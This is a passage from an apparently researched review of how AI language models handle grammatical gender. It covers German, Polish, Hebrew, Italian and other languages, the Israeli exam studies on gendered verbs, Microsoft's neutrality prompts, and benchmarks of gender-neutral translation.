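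*Männer* ("men") was the most probable word after all eight forms, even the feminine *Tierärztinnen*. The inclusive forms did raise the probability of "women" and "people". The choice among the three words accounted for about 33% of the variation in log probability, and its interaction with the preceding form accounted for only 5%.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The German example reads *einige Männer*, "some men", where the English version has "some of the men", so the German men could be other people who happen to be on the steps. A word that often follows *einige* is also more probable to begin with. When Bartl and colleagues let the model write its own continuations in a pilot with 160 items, the masculine bias was less marked. Inclusive nouns generally led to neutral continuations, though perhaps because the model often repeated the phrase it had just been given.

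The results for German pronouns are different. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on sentences such as *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends"). The article and noun show that the vet is a woman, so the missing word should be *sie* ("she"). The other options were *er* ("he") and two new gender-neutral pronouns, *en* and *xier*. The models were almost perfect with masculine and feminine nouns, even without an earlier sentence as context.

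The models became much less reliable when Mewes and colleagues inserted up to five sentences about a second person with a different pronoun. Averaged over all the tests with an introductory sentence, accuracy was 67% for *er* and 63% for *sie*, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most errors repeated the second person's pronoun, so the models mixed up the two people and showed no general preference for the masculine.

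The two German results are compatible because a model can follow agreement rules accurately and still favour men where the rules allow either gender. Grammar requires *sie* after *die Tierärztin*, but nothing requires the next people in a story to be women because the previous ones were.

The models did worse with the new pronouns. After an inclusive noun such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*, they almost never chose *en* or *xier* unless an earlier sentence had used one. When one had, average accuracy was 67% for *xier*, with large variation, and 23% for *en*. Mewes and colleagues compared probabilities and didn't test chat or reasoning models, so a current chatbot that a user has told about *xier* might do better or worse.

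A developer can also ask for neutral German. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2026 study by Schmidt and Hess, who found that a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) requiring gender neutrality substantially increased neutral and mixed forms.

### Training models to write inclusive Polish

Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) retrained language models to write gender-inclusive Polish in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*. They wanted text that makes women visible, so their guidelines favour naming both genders over avoiding gender. A writer can use a full pair, as in *pacjenci i pacjentki* ("patients", masculine and feminine), separate the forms with a slash, or shorten them with an asterisk. Under these guidelines, a woman's job title should be feminine. Neutral expressions are also acceptable, such as *personel medyczny* ("medical staff")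 in place of "doctors and nurses".

The guidelines depend on context. In Polish, "Patients rated Eye Clinic positively" needs both the masculine and feminine words for "patients", but the same sentence about Medifem, a women's clinic, needs only the feminine *pacjentki*. Verbs and adjectives must agree with the nouns the writer chooses.

Six trained linguists applied these rules to legal texts, parliamentary transcripts and a general collection of Polish writing. Two linguists independently rewrote each text, and a third reviewed the results. In one passage about a piano competition, *8 Polaków* ("8 Poles", masculine) became *8 Pol\*aków/ek*, which adds the feminine ending. The passage's word for a Russian woman pianist was already feminine. The linguists changed about 45% of the texts but only about 2% of the words, so a model also has to learn to leave most words alone.

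The resulting dataset has 23,532 training examples for this kind of rewriting, each with an instruction, an original passage and an inclusive version. Wróblewska and Żuk used them to train seven open models with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable values and leaves the models' original ones unchanged. They tested the models on 5,278 other examples.

For scoring, they looked only at the changes. Precision is the share of a model's changes that match the linguists' version, and recall is the share of the linguists' changes that the model made. The F1 score combines them:

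F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best results came from Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters.

| Version of Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Original, with a few examples | 1.2 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Original, with the guidelines in English | 1.7 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Retrained | 72.7 | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Retrained, with the guidelines in English | 58.7 | 59.2 | 59.0 |

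The gain from 0.5 to 68.7 is real, but the low starting score exaggerates it. One of the published instructions asks the model to rewrite a text in standard Polish without "harmful and exclusionary" content and doesn't mention gender. That gives an untrained model little reason to change *Polaków*. The model also rewrote far more of each passage than necessary, which greatly lowered its precision. The version with the guidelines is a fairer comparison, and it still made only 15% of the required changes. A larger current model might follow the same guidelines without retraining, but this experiment can't establish that.

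Retraining only slightly reduced general ability. Bielik's accuracy on a set of Polish exam questions fell from 56.6% to 55.7%. Translating from English into inclusive Polish was harder. On the human-written test set, the retrained versions' translations were less similar to the reference than those the original model produced when given a few examples. Wróblewska and Żuk point out that a good inclusive translation can get a low similarity score because it uses a different form from the reference.

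None of this training was about addressing a user. The guidelines also advise against the asterisk in transcripts of conversations, which suggests it would be a poor fit for a chatbot's replies. The dataset contains no non-binary forms.

### No direct test of how chatbots address an unknown user

The obvious experiment is to write to a chatbot without revealing one's gender and see which gendered forms it uses in reply. A literature search found no such test of a current chatbot in Hebrew, Arabic, Russian, Polish or Spanish. One may exist, particularly in Arabic, Russian or Spanish, where the search was less thorough. Still, this is the most important gap in the evidence, because a chatbot can hardly avoid choosing a gendered form for long in these languages.

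The closest studies do not measure how chatbots address users in French, German or Polish. Sitaram and colleagues had models summarise conversations between other people. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) reports that most models used masculine forms when translating English sentences that left gender open into Arabic. One model, Cohere's Command R from August 2024, often used feminine forms. The paper suggests that this may be an implicit way of reducing bias, but using feminine forms for an unknown person also means guessing their gender.

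The Hebrew evidence is an anecdote. In Ynetnews' *Artificial intelligence inherits human bias, reinforcing gender stereotypes*, the AI researcher Gayle Gilboa-Freedman describes asking ChatGPT to translate two sentences that don't address anyone, "The doctor gave me medicine" and "The nurse cleaned my bed". ChatGPT made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman.

Two other papers discuss the gender a chatbot gives itself. Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that models writing in the first person often copy the user's gender or switch between genders. This would be awkward in Polish, but Dawidek's experiments test how software splits words into pieces, not how often this happens. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual health chatbot that wrote Urdu in the Latin alphabet and referred to itself in the feminine without being told to. One participant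 hesitated to use it while unsure of its gender and felt more comfortable after deciding it was female. The chatbot's subject may have influenced its use of feminine forms, so a chatbot for car repairs might not do the same.

A direct test would not be difficult to run. A Polish user can ask *Jak zresetować hasło?* ("How do I reset a password?") without indicating gender. If the chatbot replies "Have you tried...?" in the familiar form, it must choose *próbowałeś* for a man or *próbowałaś* for a woman, write both, or reword the question. Researchers could send many such messages and count each outcome, along with the replies in which no choice arose. They would need to check verbs and adjectives as well as nouns, since the program from the French study would miss both *próbowałeś* and *próbowałaś*.

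## What addressing women in the masculine did to exam scores in Israel

A chatbot that asks a Hebrew speaker to write something has to choose between *ktov* for a man and *kitvi* for a woman. No study seems to have measured how the wrong choice affects the user. The closest evidence comes from two Israeli studies that compared the exam scores of people whose instructions used different forms of this kind of verb.

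### An online maths test with one verb changed

In *The effect of language on performance*, Kricheli-Katz and Regev (2021) gave 963 Hebrew-speaking adults in Israel six maths questions from past university entrance exams. Participants took the test online, with no time limit. About half read instructions that used the masculine singular form of "answer", and the rest read the feminine singular form, whatever their gender. Nothing else in the test differed. The main analysis covers the 759 participants who were born in Israel.

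On average, women scored 54.5% with the masculine verb and 59.5% with the feminine one. Men scored 70.1% with the masculine and 64.0% with the feminine. Both groups scored five or six points higher when the verb matched their gender. According to Kricheli-Katz and Regev, the gap between women and men was a third smaller when each group read the matching form than when everyone read the masculine.

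The statistical evidence for the women's gain is borderline. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.032 for men and 0.059 for women. In the study's own regression, the women's p-value was 0.129, or 0.066 after adjusting for age, education, income and political affiliation.

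Women also spent 1.18 minutes longer on the test when the verb was feminine (p = 0.033), while men spent 1.44 minutes less (p = 0.063). The average time was about six minutes, so these differences are large. Kricheli-Katz and Regev treat time as a sign of effort, although it was only weakly correlated with scores (0.24).

They also expected the verb to matter less to people who had learned Hebrew later in life. After adding immigrants to the analysis, they report that each extra year of age at immigration reduced the effect of the feminine on women by 1.1 points (p = 0.083). But that number applies to the difference between the effects on women and on men. For women alone, the same regression implies a reduction of about 0.4 points a year.

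### A possible difference between two waves of participants

The 2021 paper states that the researchers assigned participants to the two forms at random. But according to a footnote in an earlier draft, Kricheli Katz and Regev's *Do Gendered Languages Fail Women in Math?*, they assigned the forms by recruitment wave because of a technical difficulty. In the first wave, all the women read the feminine and all the men read the masculine. In the second, they reversed the forms.

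The published averages fit the footnote. Women averaged 57.8% overall, which is possible only if about two thirds of them read the feminine wording. Men averaged 68.0%, which likewise implies that about two thirds of them read the masculine wording. Assigning individuals at random should have produced roughly equal groups. A first wave twice the size of the second would produce these proportions.

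Arranging the scores by wave changes how they look.

| Wave | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (verb matches gender) | 59.5% | 70.1% | 10.6 points |
| Second (verb conflicts with gender) | 54.5% | 64.0% | 9.5 points |

Both sexes scored lower in the second wave, and the gap between them hardly changed. Verbs in the wrong gender could have caused both declines, but so could anything else that made the second wave's participants less able or less motivated. That would also explain why both sexes spent less time on the test. The study's strongest statistical result, a 12-point difference between women's and men's responses to the feminine, is the sum of the two declines, so it has the same weakness.

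Kricheli Katz and Regev defend the design in the footnote, noting that each wave was nationally representative and that the two were balanced. The p-values already allow for chance differences between the waves, but not for a change in circumstances between them. Regev and Kricheli-Katz (2020) archived the data under the same title, along with data from two other experiments. The archived data date from December 2016 and July 2018, but the archive doesn't link those dates to particular waves.

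Those two experiments don't appear to have this problem, since their averages are consistent with random assignment of individuals, but their results for women went in opposite directions. On a reading test about empathy, women scored 56.6% with the masculine verb and 51% with the feminine (p = 0.042). The other experiment gave people a minute to write long words in alphabetical order. Women's words totalled 40.8 letters with the masculine and 45 with the feminine (p = 0.058). Men also wrote more with the feminine, 41.2 letters against 38.2, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

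### The entrance exam's change to the plural

In the second study, the Israeli institute that runs the university entrance exam changed the wording for everyone, so there were no recruitment waves. The exam addressed each test taker in the masculine singular until December 2009, and in the masculine plural after that. "Write", for example, changed from *ktov* to *kitvu*. Hebrew also has a feminine plural, but people rarely use it in everyday speech, and they understand the masculine plural as addressing both men and women. The masculine plural is therefore partly neutral, though still grammatically masculine.

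*Gender-Neutral Language and Gender Disparities* (Cohen, Karelitz and colleagues, 2023) used this change as a natural experiment. Two of the five researchers work at the institute, which had reused some sections of the exam after the change, so the team could compare answers to questions that differed only in their form of address. The data cover 154,265 people who took the Hebrew exam for the first time between 2000 and 2012. Of these, 45,082 answered one of nine repeated quantitative sections and the rest answered one of 24 verbal sections.

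A simple comparison of women's scores before and after 2009 would be misleading, because scores were rising anyway. Women's success rate in the quantitative sections went from 59.5% to 63.2%, and men's from 68.7% to 70.7%. But most questions never addressed the test taker at all, so the new policy left their wording alone. Cohen and colleagues used them as a comparison:

Effect = (*W*<sub>affected</sub> − *W*<sub>other</sub>) − (*M*<sub>affected</sub> − *M*<sub>other</sub>)

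*W* is the change in women's success rate, *M* is the change in men's, "affected" means questions whose verb changed, and "other" means questions without a form of address. Subtracting the change on the other questions removes any general improvement, and subtracting the men's result removes anything that made the affected questions easier for everyone. The full regression also compares each person's answers with one another, so a stronger group of test takers after 2009 would not by itself create an effect.

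The change raised women's performance on the affected quantitative questions by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6. Men's performance on those questions didn't change, although the wording had gone from singular to plural for them too, so it's less likely that the plural itself made the questions easier. In the verbal sections, neither women nor men improved on the affected questions, and the estimate for women relative to men was zero, with a standard error of 0.3.

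Cohen and colleagues describe the gain as a fifth of the roughly eight-point gap between men and women. This applies only to the affected questions, which made up about two of the 25 in a quantitative section, so the gain amounts to about one extra correct answer per section for every 33 women. The true effect could be larger if a masculine verb in one question also affects how a woman answers the next few, since this method would not detect that.

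### Many test takers but few questions

The quantitative analysis includes 45,082 people, but chance could still affect the estimate because it rests on only about 18 affected questions. If women improved on a few of them for an unrelated reason, such as a change in how schools taught a topic, the verb's estimated effect would include that improvement, and adding more test takers wouldn't correct the error.

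Cohen and colleagues ran a placebo test to address this. They picked two questions at random, treated them as if their wording had changed, calculated the "effect" and repeated this 1,000 times. The paper reports that fewer than 10% of the results exceeded the real one. In their conference slides, *Gendered Language in Standardized Tests* (Cohen, Karelitz and colleagues, 2023), the top 5% of the random results were above 1.8 points. The real result of 1.5 points therefore falls short of the usual standard for significance, and is weaker evidence than its standard error of 0.6 suggests.

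The people taking the exam also changed. The share of quantitative test takers born in Israel fell from 76% before the new wording to 68% after it, and the later test takers had more educated parents. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in overall ability, but not differences in which questions they find hard. The estimate was still 1.5 points among people born in Israel, and it was 1.3 points after a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each question.

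Another check used questions with words that are ambiguous in Hebrew spelling. "You must," for example, is spelled the same whether it is read as *alecha* (to a man) or *alayich* (to a woman), so a woman taking the old exam could read it as feminine. Changing these questions to the plural should therefore have had little effect on women, and the estimated effect was 0.5 points, not significantly different from zero. This fits the theory, but the difference between 0.5 and 1.5 is small given that each estimate has a standard error of about 0.6.

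Preliminary results for the whole exam, also in the slides, are harder to reconcile with the explanation. After 2009, women gained 0.6 points on men in maths and 0.4 in verbal reasoning, but fell a further 1.7 points behind in English, on a scale that goes up to 150. Either the new wording caused the verbal gain, and so helped women outside maths as well, or something else caused it and may also have contributed to the gain in maths.

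The 2023 study still seems to be a working paper. Harvard Law School's *Gender & Sexuality* list gave no journal for it in September 2026. Neither Israeli study seems to have been independently replicated.

### Stereotype threat and its replication record

Both studies attribute their results to stereotype threat, the theory that people do worse at a task when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. On this account, a masculine verb reminds a woman of her gender, and so of the belief that women are bad at maths. The resulting anxiety, distraction or loss of effort lowers her score. The theory also explains why the verb had no effect on verbal questions, where the stereotype about women is not negative. Kricheli-Katz and Regev extend it to the empathy test, where they think the masculine verb helped women by reminding them of a flattering stereotype.

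The evidence for stereotype threat is mixed. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* (Inglis and O'Hagan, 2022) reviews the research on women and maths. A meta-analysis of 47 laboratory studies found that stereotype threat lowered women's scores by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. The meta-analysis includes a warning that publication bias, the preference of journals for studies that find an effect, might have "seriously distorted" this figure. Another review covered 23 attempts to replicate the original experiment. Only 55% had consistent results, and half of those did so only after adjusting for participants' earlier maths attainment.

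Kricheli-Katz and Regev cite a similar finding, that merely asking women their gender before a maths test lowers their scores. It comes from a reanalysis of a study of an American exam, and the original researchers considered the effect too small to matter in practice. Inglis and O'Hagan tested the idea in a British maths competition for pupils aged about 11 to 13, using an analysis plan registered in advance. Some of the 1,169 pupils stated their gender before the questions and the rest afterwards. Girls who stated it first scored slightly higher (47.3 against 45.0), the opposite of the predicted effect, but the difference was within the range of chance.

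This weakens the argument that the Israeli results are credible because a well-established theory predicts them, but it doesn't refute the results. Stating one's gender once is different from reading a verb in the wrong gender, and the competition mattered less to pupils than an entrance exam does to applicants. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a change of less than about a third of a standard deviation in the gap between boys and girls, and the average effect in the laboratory is smaller than that.

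The theory is also hard to reconcile with an experiment that appears in Kricheli Katz and Regev's draft but not in the 2021 paper. Women answered reading questions about playwrights and philosophy, taken from a past entrance exam, and scored 49.4% when addressed in the feminine and 44.2% in the masculine (p < 0.1). Kricheli Katz and Regev attribute this to a general stereotype that men are more competent. But a general stereotype should also have affected the verbal sections of the real exam, where Cohen and colleagues found no effect. One possible explanation is that the two studies made different comparisons, since the exam never used the feminine.

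A verb in the wrong gender could also have a simpler effect, which is to slow reading. In *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, Szuba, Redl and de Hoop (2022) timed 88 Polish speakers as they read short stories that addressed them as "you". Each story contained a masculine verb, a feminine verb or a verbal noun with no gender. People read a verb faster when it matched their gender, and the difference was similar for women and men. This surprised the researchers, who had expected men to have more trouble with a mismatch because Polish speakers often use the masculine for an unknown reader but never the feminine. People read the genderless form no faster than the wrong gender, so the results don't show whether a wrong form slows readers down or a right one speeds them up.

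### From an exam to a chat

These studies are more relevant to chatbots than most research on masculine generics, because they examine forms of "you" rather than nouns like "doctor" or "mechanic". Assistants use the verbs "answer", "write" and "choose" all the time. A Hebrew chatbot that sets practice questions for the entrance exam would reproduce the studies' conditions quite closely, so the results give its developers a reason to care about the gender of its verbs.

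Most chats are not maths tests, though, and the exam results give no reason to expect an effect on other tasks. When a woman asks for a recipe, for example, whether she trusts the assistant, finds it irritating or stops using it might matter more than how well she performs, and neither study measured any of these. An exam also addresses everyone in the same way, so she can read its masculine forms as a convention. She may be less forgiving of an assistant that has been talking to her for weeks. Repeated use of the masculine could make the effect worse, or she could stop noticing it, and a single exam can't show which. The claim in Android's developer guide that addressing people in the wrong gender harms their performance is therefore too broad.

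The results also don't support switching the default to the feminine. Taken at face value, the 2021 experiment implies that changing the verb from masculine to feminine for everyone would raise women's maths scores by 5.0 points and lower men's by 6.1. If the difference between waves caused the pattern, there is no good evidence for either number. The Polish reading times, which don't depend on those waves, also suggest that a wrong feminine slows men about as much as a wrong masculine slows women. Kricheli-Katz and Regev recommend letting people choose their form.

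The masculine plural has better evidence behind it for addressing someone whose gender is unknown. Besides the evidence from the entrance exam, *האם השפה העברית מכשילה נשים?* (2021) ("Does the Hebrew Language Fail Women?"), a Hebrew article by the same two researchers, reports an experiment that tested the masculine plural and a slashed form that shows both genders. Women had their best results in the whole project with the masculine plural, and it didn't lower men's scores.

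The plural is easy to use on a help page or in an error message, where *nasu shuv* ("try again") can address all users. It is more awkward in a conversation with one person, because Hebrew doesn't use the plural as a polite "you" the way French does. A chatbot could sometimes use words like *alecha* and *alayich*, which are spelled the same, but a voice assistant would have to pronounce one or the other.

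## Gender-neutral wording and Microsoft's instructions for 42 languages

The masculine plural is a solution for Hebrew, but writers of Italian or German need other methods. Wording that sounds normal in one language can be ungrammatical in another, so Sitaram and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, wrote separate instructions for 42 languages and dialects. Developers can add these instructions to the prompt of any application that uses a language model.

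### From style guides to prompts

The team started with Microsoft's style guides, which explain how to write inclusively in each language. They asked ten native speakers of each language to rate their agreement with the guide from 1 to 5 and to say how they would handle gender neutrality themselves. About three quarters of the participants had some linguistics training, so they may have been more patient with the subject than most users would be.

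Agreement averaged 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English. It was 4.8 for Welsh and 4.7 for Spanish, but 3.9 for Croatian, 3.8 for German in Switzerland, 3.7 for German in Germany and 3.4 for Hebrew. With ten raters, one person answering 1 instead of 5 lowers the average by 0.4, so the gap between Croatian and German is too small to be meaningful, although Hebrew does stand out.

The German dispute was mainly about the asterisk in words like *Schüler\*innen* ("pupils"), which some participants wanted and others rejected as non-standard. Hebrew has a similar device, a dot or dash before the feminine ending, but a participant wrote that neither is acceptable and both may harm the flow of reading. One Croatian speaker compared the whole project to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". A Russian speaker thought neutral forms might offend people.

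A high score didn't rule out such complaints. Spanish had one of the highest, yet participants warned that neutral forms would produce malformed sentences.

Sitaram and colleagues then revised the instructions. In the German version, the model should first look for a neutral noun, using endings such as *-kraft* or *-personal*, or a general word such as *Personen*, without inventing words that sound unnatural. If nothing else works, it can use an asterisk, but only if the user has already done so. This leaves a gap when no neutral noun exists and the user has never typed an asterisk. The model would then presumably have to use the masculine or name both genders, and the instructions discourage both.

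Another German instruction is to turn general statements about "the user" into sentences with *Sie* ("you"). This works because *Sie* has no gender. In Hebrew it would make things worse, because both "you" and the verb after it would need a gender.

### Ways to avoid a gendered form

Most of the examples below are things an assistant might write to a user.

| Method | Example | Instead of | Main cost |
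|---|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | Italian *L'utenza riceverà un avviso* ("Users will receive a notice") | *Gli utenti riceveranno…* | Sounds bureaucratic and can't address one person |
| Word with one form for everyone | Spanish *Eres responsable de la cuenta* ("You are responsible for the account") | *Eres el encargado / la encargada…* | An article or adjective can bring gender back |
| Plural | German *Liebe Mitarbeitende* ("Dear staff") | *Liebe Mitarbeiter* | Suits only groups |
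| Passive | Arabic *Yurja idkhal kalimat al-murur* ("Entry of the password is requested") | *Adkhil / adkhili…* | Longer and more distant |
| Infinitive | Hebrew *Na lehazin sisma* ("Please enter a password") | *Hazen / hazini…* | Sounds like a form or a sign |
| Impersonal verb | Polish *Czy udało się zalogować?* ("Did the login work?") | *Czy zalogowałeś / zalogowałaś się?* | Doesn't mention the user |
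| Nominal phrase | Portuguese *Boas-vindas!* ("Welcome!") | *Bem-vindo / bem-vinda!* | Works for short messages, less well for explanations |
| Paired forms | French *Cher client, chère cliente* ("Dear customer") | *Cher client* | Length, and no form for people who are neither |
| Typographic mark | German *Liebe\*r Kund\*in* ("Dear customer"), Hebrew *muchan.a* ("ready") | *Lieber Kunde*, *muchan* | Non-standard, and awkward to read aloud |

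A method that works in one language may fail in another. German *die Teilnehmenden* ("the participants") is neutral because German has only one plural article. In Italian, as Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Gender*, a writer still has to choose between masculine *i partecipanti* and feminine *le partecipanti*. Similarly, the Italian imperative *allega il documento* ("attach the document") suits any user, but Hebrew imperatives are gendered, which caused trouble in the exam studies.

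In German, the asterisk stands between the masculine and feminine parts of a word, but in Italian it replaces the ending, as in *tutt\** for *tutti* or *tutte* ("everyone"). *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Italians use such marks mostly on social media and in online LGBTQIA+ communities, and that they are generally not accepted in formal writing. Neutral rewording is increasingly common in formal writing, and institutions and universities endorse it.

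Rewording can also help when the assistant writes in the user's voice. Piergentili and colleagues give the example *Spero di essere stato chiaro su questo punto* ("I hope I have been clear on this point"), which marks the writer as a man. A professional translator changed it to *Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza questo punto* ("I hope I have expressed this point clearly"), where the participle *espresso* doesn't have to agree with the writer as *stato* does. Both sentences have eight words, though the second is a little stiffer.

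Gender-neutral wording sometimes changes the meaning of a sentence. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) includes a Spanish sentence that begins *Los pensionistas están a favor* ("Pensioners are in favour"). The neutral version begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"), which is a weaker claim.

A sentence rarely has one obvious gender-neutral version. When three professionals rewrote the same 200 sentences, all three chose the same wording only 9% of the time in German, 11% in Spanish and 15% in Greek.

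### What the language authorities accept

A sentence such as *Na lehazin sisma* follows ordinary grammar, so it doesn't need anyone's approval. Official positions matter mainly for typographic marks, new pronouns and, in Spanish, paired forms.

The German-language spelling council, the Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung (2021), supported addressing everyone sensitively but did not recommend adding gender marks (an asterisk, underscore or colon inside a word) to the official rules "at this time". Its *Beschluss des Rats für deutsche Rechtschreibung vom 14.07.2023* (2023) proposed a new passage on special characters, a category that includes § and %. Henning Lobin (2023), a linguist and council member, explains in *Was der Rechtschreibrat beschlossen hat* that the council voted unanimously to place gender marks in this category. Some newspapers reported the vote as a continued ban and others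 as partial recognition.

The outcome is closer to non-recognition than to a general ban. The 2024 edition of the rules doesn't provide for the asterisk or underscore, according to *Vielfalt in der Sprache schützen und fördern* (2025), a position paper from the Deutscher Kulturrat, the umbrella body for German cultural organisations. According to the council's *Pressemitteilung vom 15.12.2023* (2023), the rules apply to schools and public administration, including the courts. Scholars of German at Universität Gießen argue that even in schools, nothing in the rules justifies marking the asterisk as an error.

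Some public bodies have gone further. A July headline on the Catholic news site kath.net, *Deutsches Auswärtiges Amt verzichtet auf Genderschreibweise* (2026), said that the German foreign ministry was giving up gendered spellings. In November, the Russian news site Life.ru (2026), citing *Die Welt*, reported that a new agreement with the ministry required the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, to drop the asterisk from official communications and teaching materials.

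The Académie française is more hostile, and declared in 2017 that inclusive writing put French in "mortal danger". That year the French government told ministries not to use inclusive writing in official texts, and it extended the restriction to schools in 2021. In Quebec, the Office québécois de la langue française discouraged non-standard neutral forms in 2021, according to Sitaram and colleagues.

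They also cite two documents from the Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy. Its 2018 style manual discourages such forms, and in a 2020 report the academy defended the masculine for mixed groups, arguing that it loses no information about the people. That argument doesn't apply when an assistant calls one woman *bienvenido*.

None of these bodies seems to have reversed its position since. An assistant can use an asterisk in a chat reply without breaking any rule that applies there, but using one in a letter drafted for a German school or a French ministry could cause the user trouble.

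### The test on meeting summaries

Sitaram and colleagues tested their instructions with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model first wrote 20 meeting transcripts in each language from the same 20 scenarios. In one scenario, a man, a woman and a person whose gender isn't identifiable discuss the launch of a soap brand. Native speakers corrected the transcripts, and GPT-4o then summarised each one with and without the instructions. For 27 of the languages, three native speakers judged the summaries.

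| Average across languages | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Gender mistakes contradict the transcript, while gender assumptions fill in what it leaves open.

The 70% figure needs a large caveat because both versions of the prompt contained the sentence "Name and specify the gender of all participants first." For the third person in the soap meeting, that comes close to requiring the model to assume a gender. GPT-4o would probably have made fewer assumptions without that sentence, and part of the improvement may come from the new instructions counteracting it.

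Assumptions fell in 96% of the languages, but mistakes fell in only 54%. In Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, the human judges found slightly more mistakes when the instructions were used, and in Russian they found many more. Each language had only 20 summaries, so a single summary changes the rate by five percentage points, and the slight increases could easily be chance. The Russian increase is harder to attribute to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian speakers had all given their style guides above-average scores, so a high score didn't guarantee that the instructions would reduce mistakes.

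GPT-4o also judged the summaries but missed these problems. It found improvements in Russian, Spanish, Hungarian and Ukrainian, where people had found the opposite. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between GPT-4o and the majority of the human judges was 0.42 for assumptions, 0.14 for mistakes and 0.03 for quality. The human judges' agreement with one another averaged 0.75. When GPT-4o compared the quality of two summaries side by side, its choice depended on which came first.

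A company that relied on the automatic scores would therefore have released the Russian instructions as an improvement.

The experiment covers only third-person text about people, so it doesn't show whether the instructions also help a model address the user.

### Can newer models write neutrally?

The main benchmark for gender-neutral translation is mGeNTE, which Savoldi and colleagues built from European Parliament proceedings. It has 1,500 English sentences for each target language (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half of the sentences specify a person's gender, and the rest leave it open. Each has a gendered translation and a neutral one written by professional translators. A good system should use gendered wording when the English specifies gender and neutral wording otherwise.

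They tested five open models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model first labelled the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral", then had to translate it accordingly. The models labelled the sentences well, with average scores between 0.88 and 0.94 out of 1. But they often wrote "neutral" and then produced a masculine translation. In many combinations of model and language, a "neutral" label led to a neutral translation less than half the time. Qwen did best overall, and results were weakest in Italian and Greek.

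To find out why, Savoldi and colleagues estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output. For word *i*, the score is

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = |**e**<sub>*i*</sub> · ∇*L*|

where **e**<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, *L* is the total score the model gave to the words it wrote, and ∇*L* measures how *L* would respond to small changes in **e**<sub>*i*</sub>. A high value means that the output depended heavily on that word.

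The label depended mostly on the task description, while the neutral translations depended more on the guidelines and the examples of neutral translations. The model's own label contributed about equally to neutral and wrongly gendered translations, so writing "neutral" did little to make the translation that followed neutral. This suggests that a developer should show a model good neutral sentences in the target language as well as telling it to be neutral. Prompts with guidelines did work better, especially for the larger models.

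Rewriting within one language seems easier, at least for a stronger model. Piergentili and colleagues asked eleven language models to neutralise the 750 Italian sentences in mGeNTE that mark gender unnecessarily. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, neutralised up to 89% of them. On an automatic similarity measure, its rewrites were about as close in meaning to the originals as the professionals' were (93.2 against 93.3). Most of the open models did much worse, usually because they left the gendered words unchanged. Models built for Italian were among the weakest. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) also found that a model's size mattered more than specialised training in Italian.

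Retraining helped smaller models write more neutrally, but they also began to add unrelated content. After training on about 163,000 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, four of the six models were more neutral than the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is at least five times their size. When Piergentili and colleagues kept only the half of the training pairs that were closest in meaning, the models stayed faithful to the original but removed less gendered wording.

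In 2026, Di Natale and colleagues tested whether models do better if they reason before answering. They had two DeepSeek models translate 272 Italian sentences, based on legal and administrative texts, into German without masculine or feminine forms. Neutral nouns and asterisks both counted as success. The ordinary model, V3, succeeded on the key word in 51% of the sentences, and the reasoning model, R1, in 75%.

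R1's extra reasoning can produce shorter gender-neutral wording. Where the Italian names a sole auditor in both genders, V3 kept the pair and used nine words, *Der einzig beauftragte Rechnungsprüfer oder die einzig beauftragte Rechnungsprüferin*. R1 used three, *Die revisionsführende Person* ("the person conducting the audit"), partly because it dropped "sole".

Reasoning didn't make whole sentences more consistent. When either model made the key word neutral, another word in the sentence still marked gender about one time in seven. Some of the German was also wrong, like the faulty inclusive forms chatbots produced in French. R1 wrote *Die Kandidat:in*, which joins a feminine article to a noun meant for everyone, and it copied the Italian asterisk into German as *All\**.

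Success rates also depend on what counts as neutral. Di Natale and colleagues treated *Schülerschaft* ("student body") as masculine because it contains *Schüler*, the masculine word for a pupil. But Microsoft's German instructions list *-schaft* among the endings for creating neutral words.

Automatic judges were particularly unreliable at detecting faulty forms. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 each matched a human annotator's classification for 88% of the translations. But of the 24 translations the annotator considered incoherent, GPT-4.1 misclassified 91% and GPT-5.1 misclassified 78%. A developer who uses a model to check gender-neutral German could therefore miss many of the sentences that would most annoy a German reader.

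Models can also use neutral wording too often. When Jourdan and colleagues explained inclusive French forms in their prompt, the models tended to use them for everyone, so the researchers had to add an instruction to use the ordinary masculine or feminine when inclusive forms weren't called for. An assistant that did the same would write neutrally about a woman who had just said she was a woman, which Sitaram and colleagues count as misgendering.

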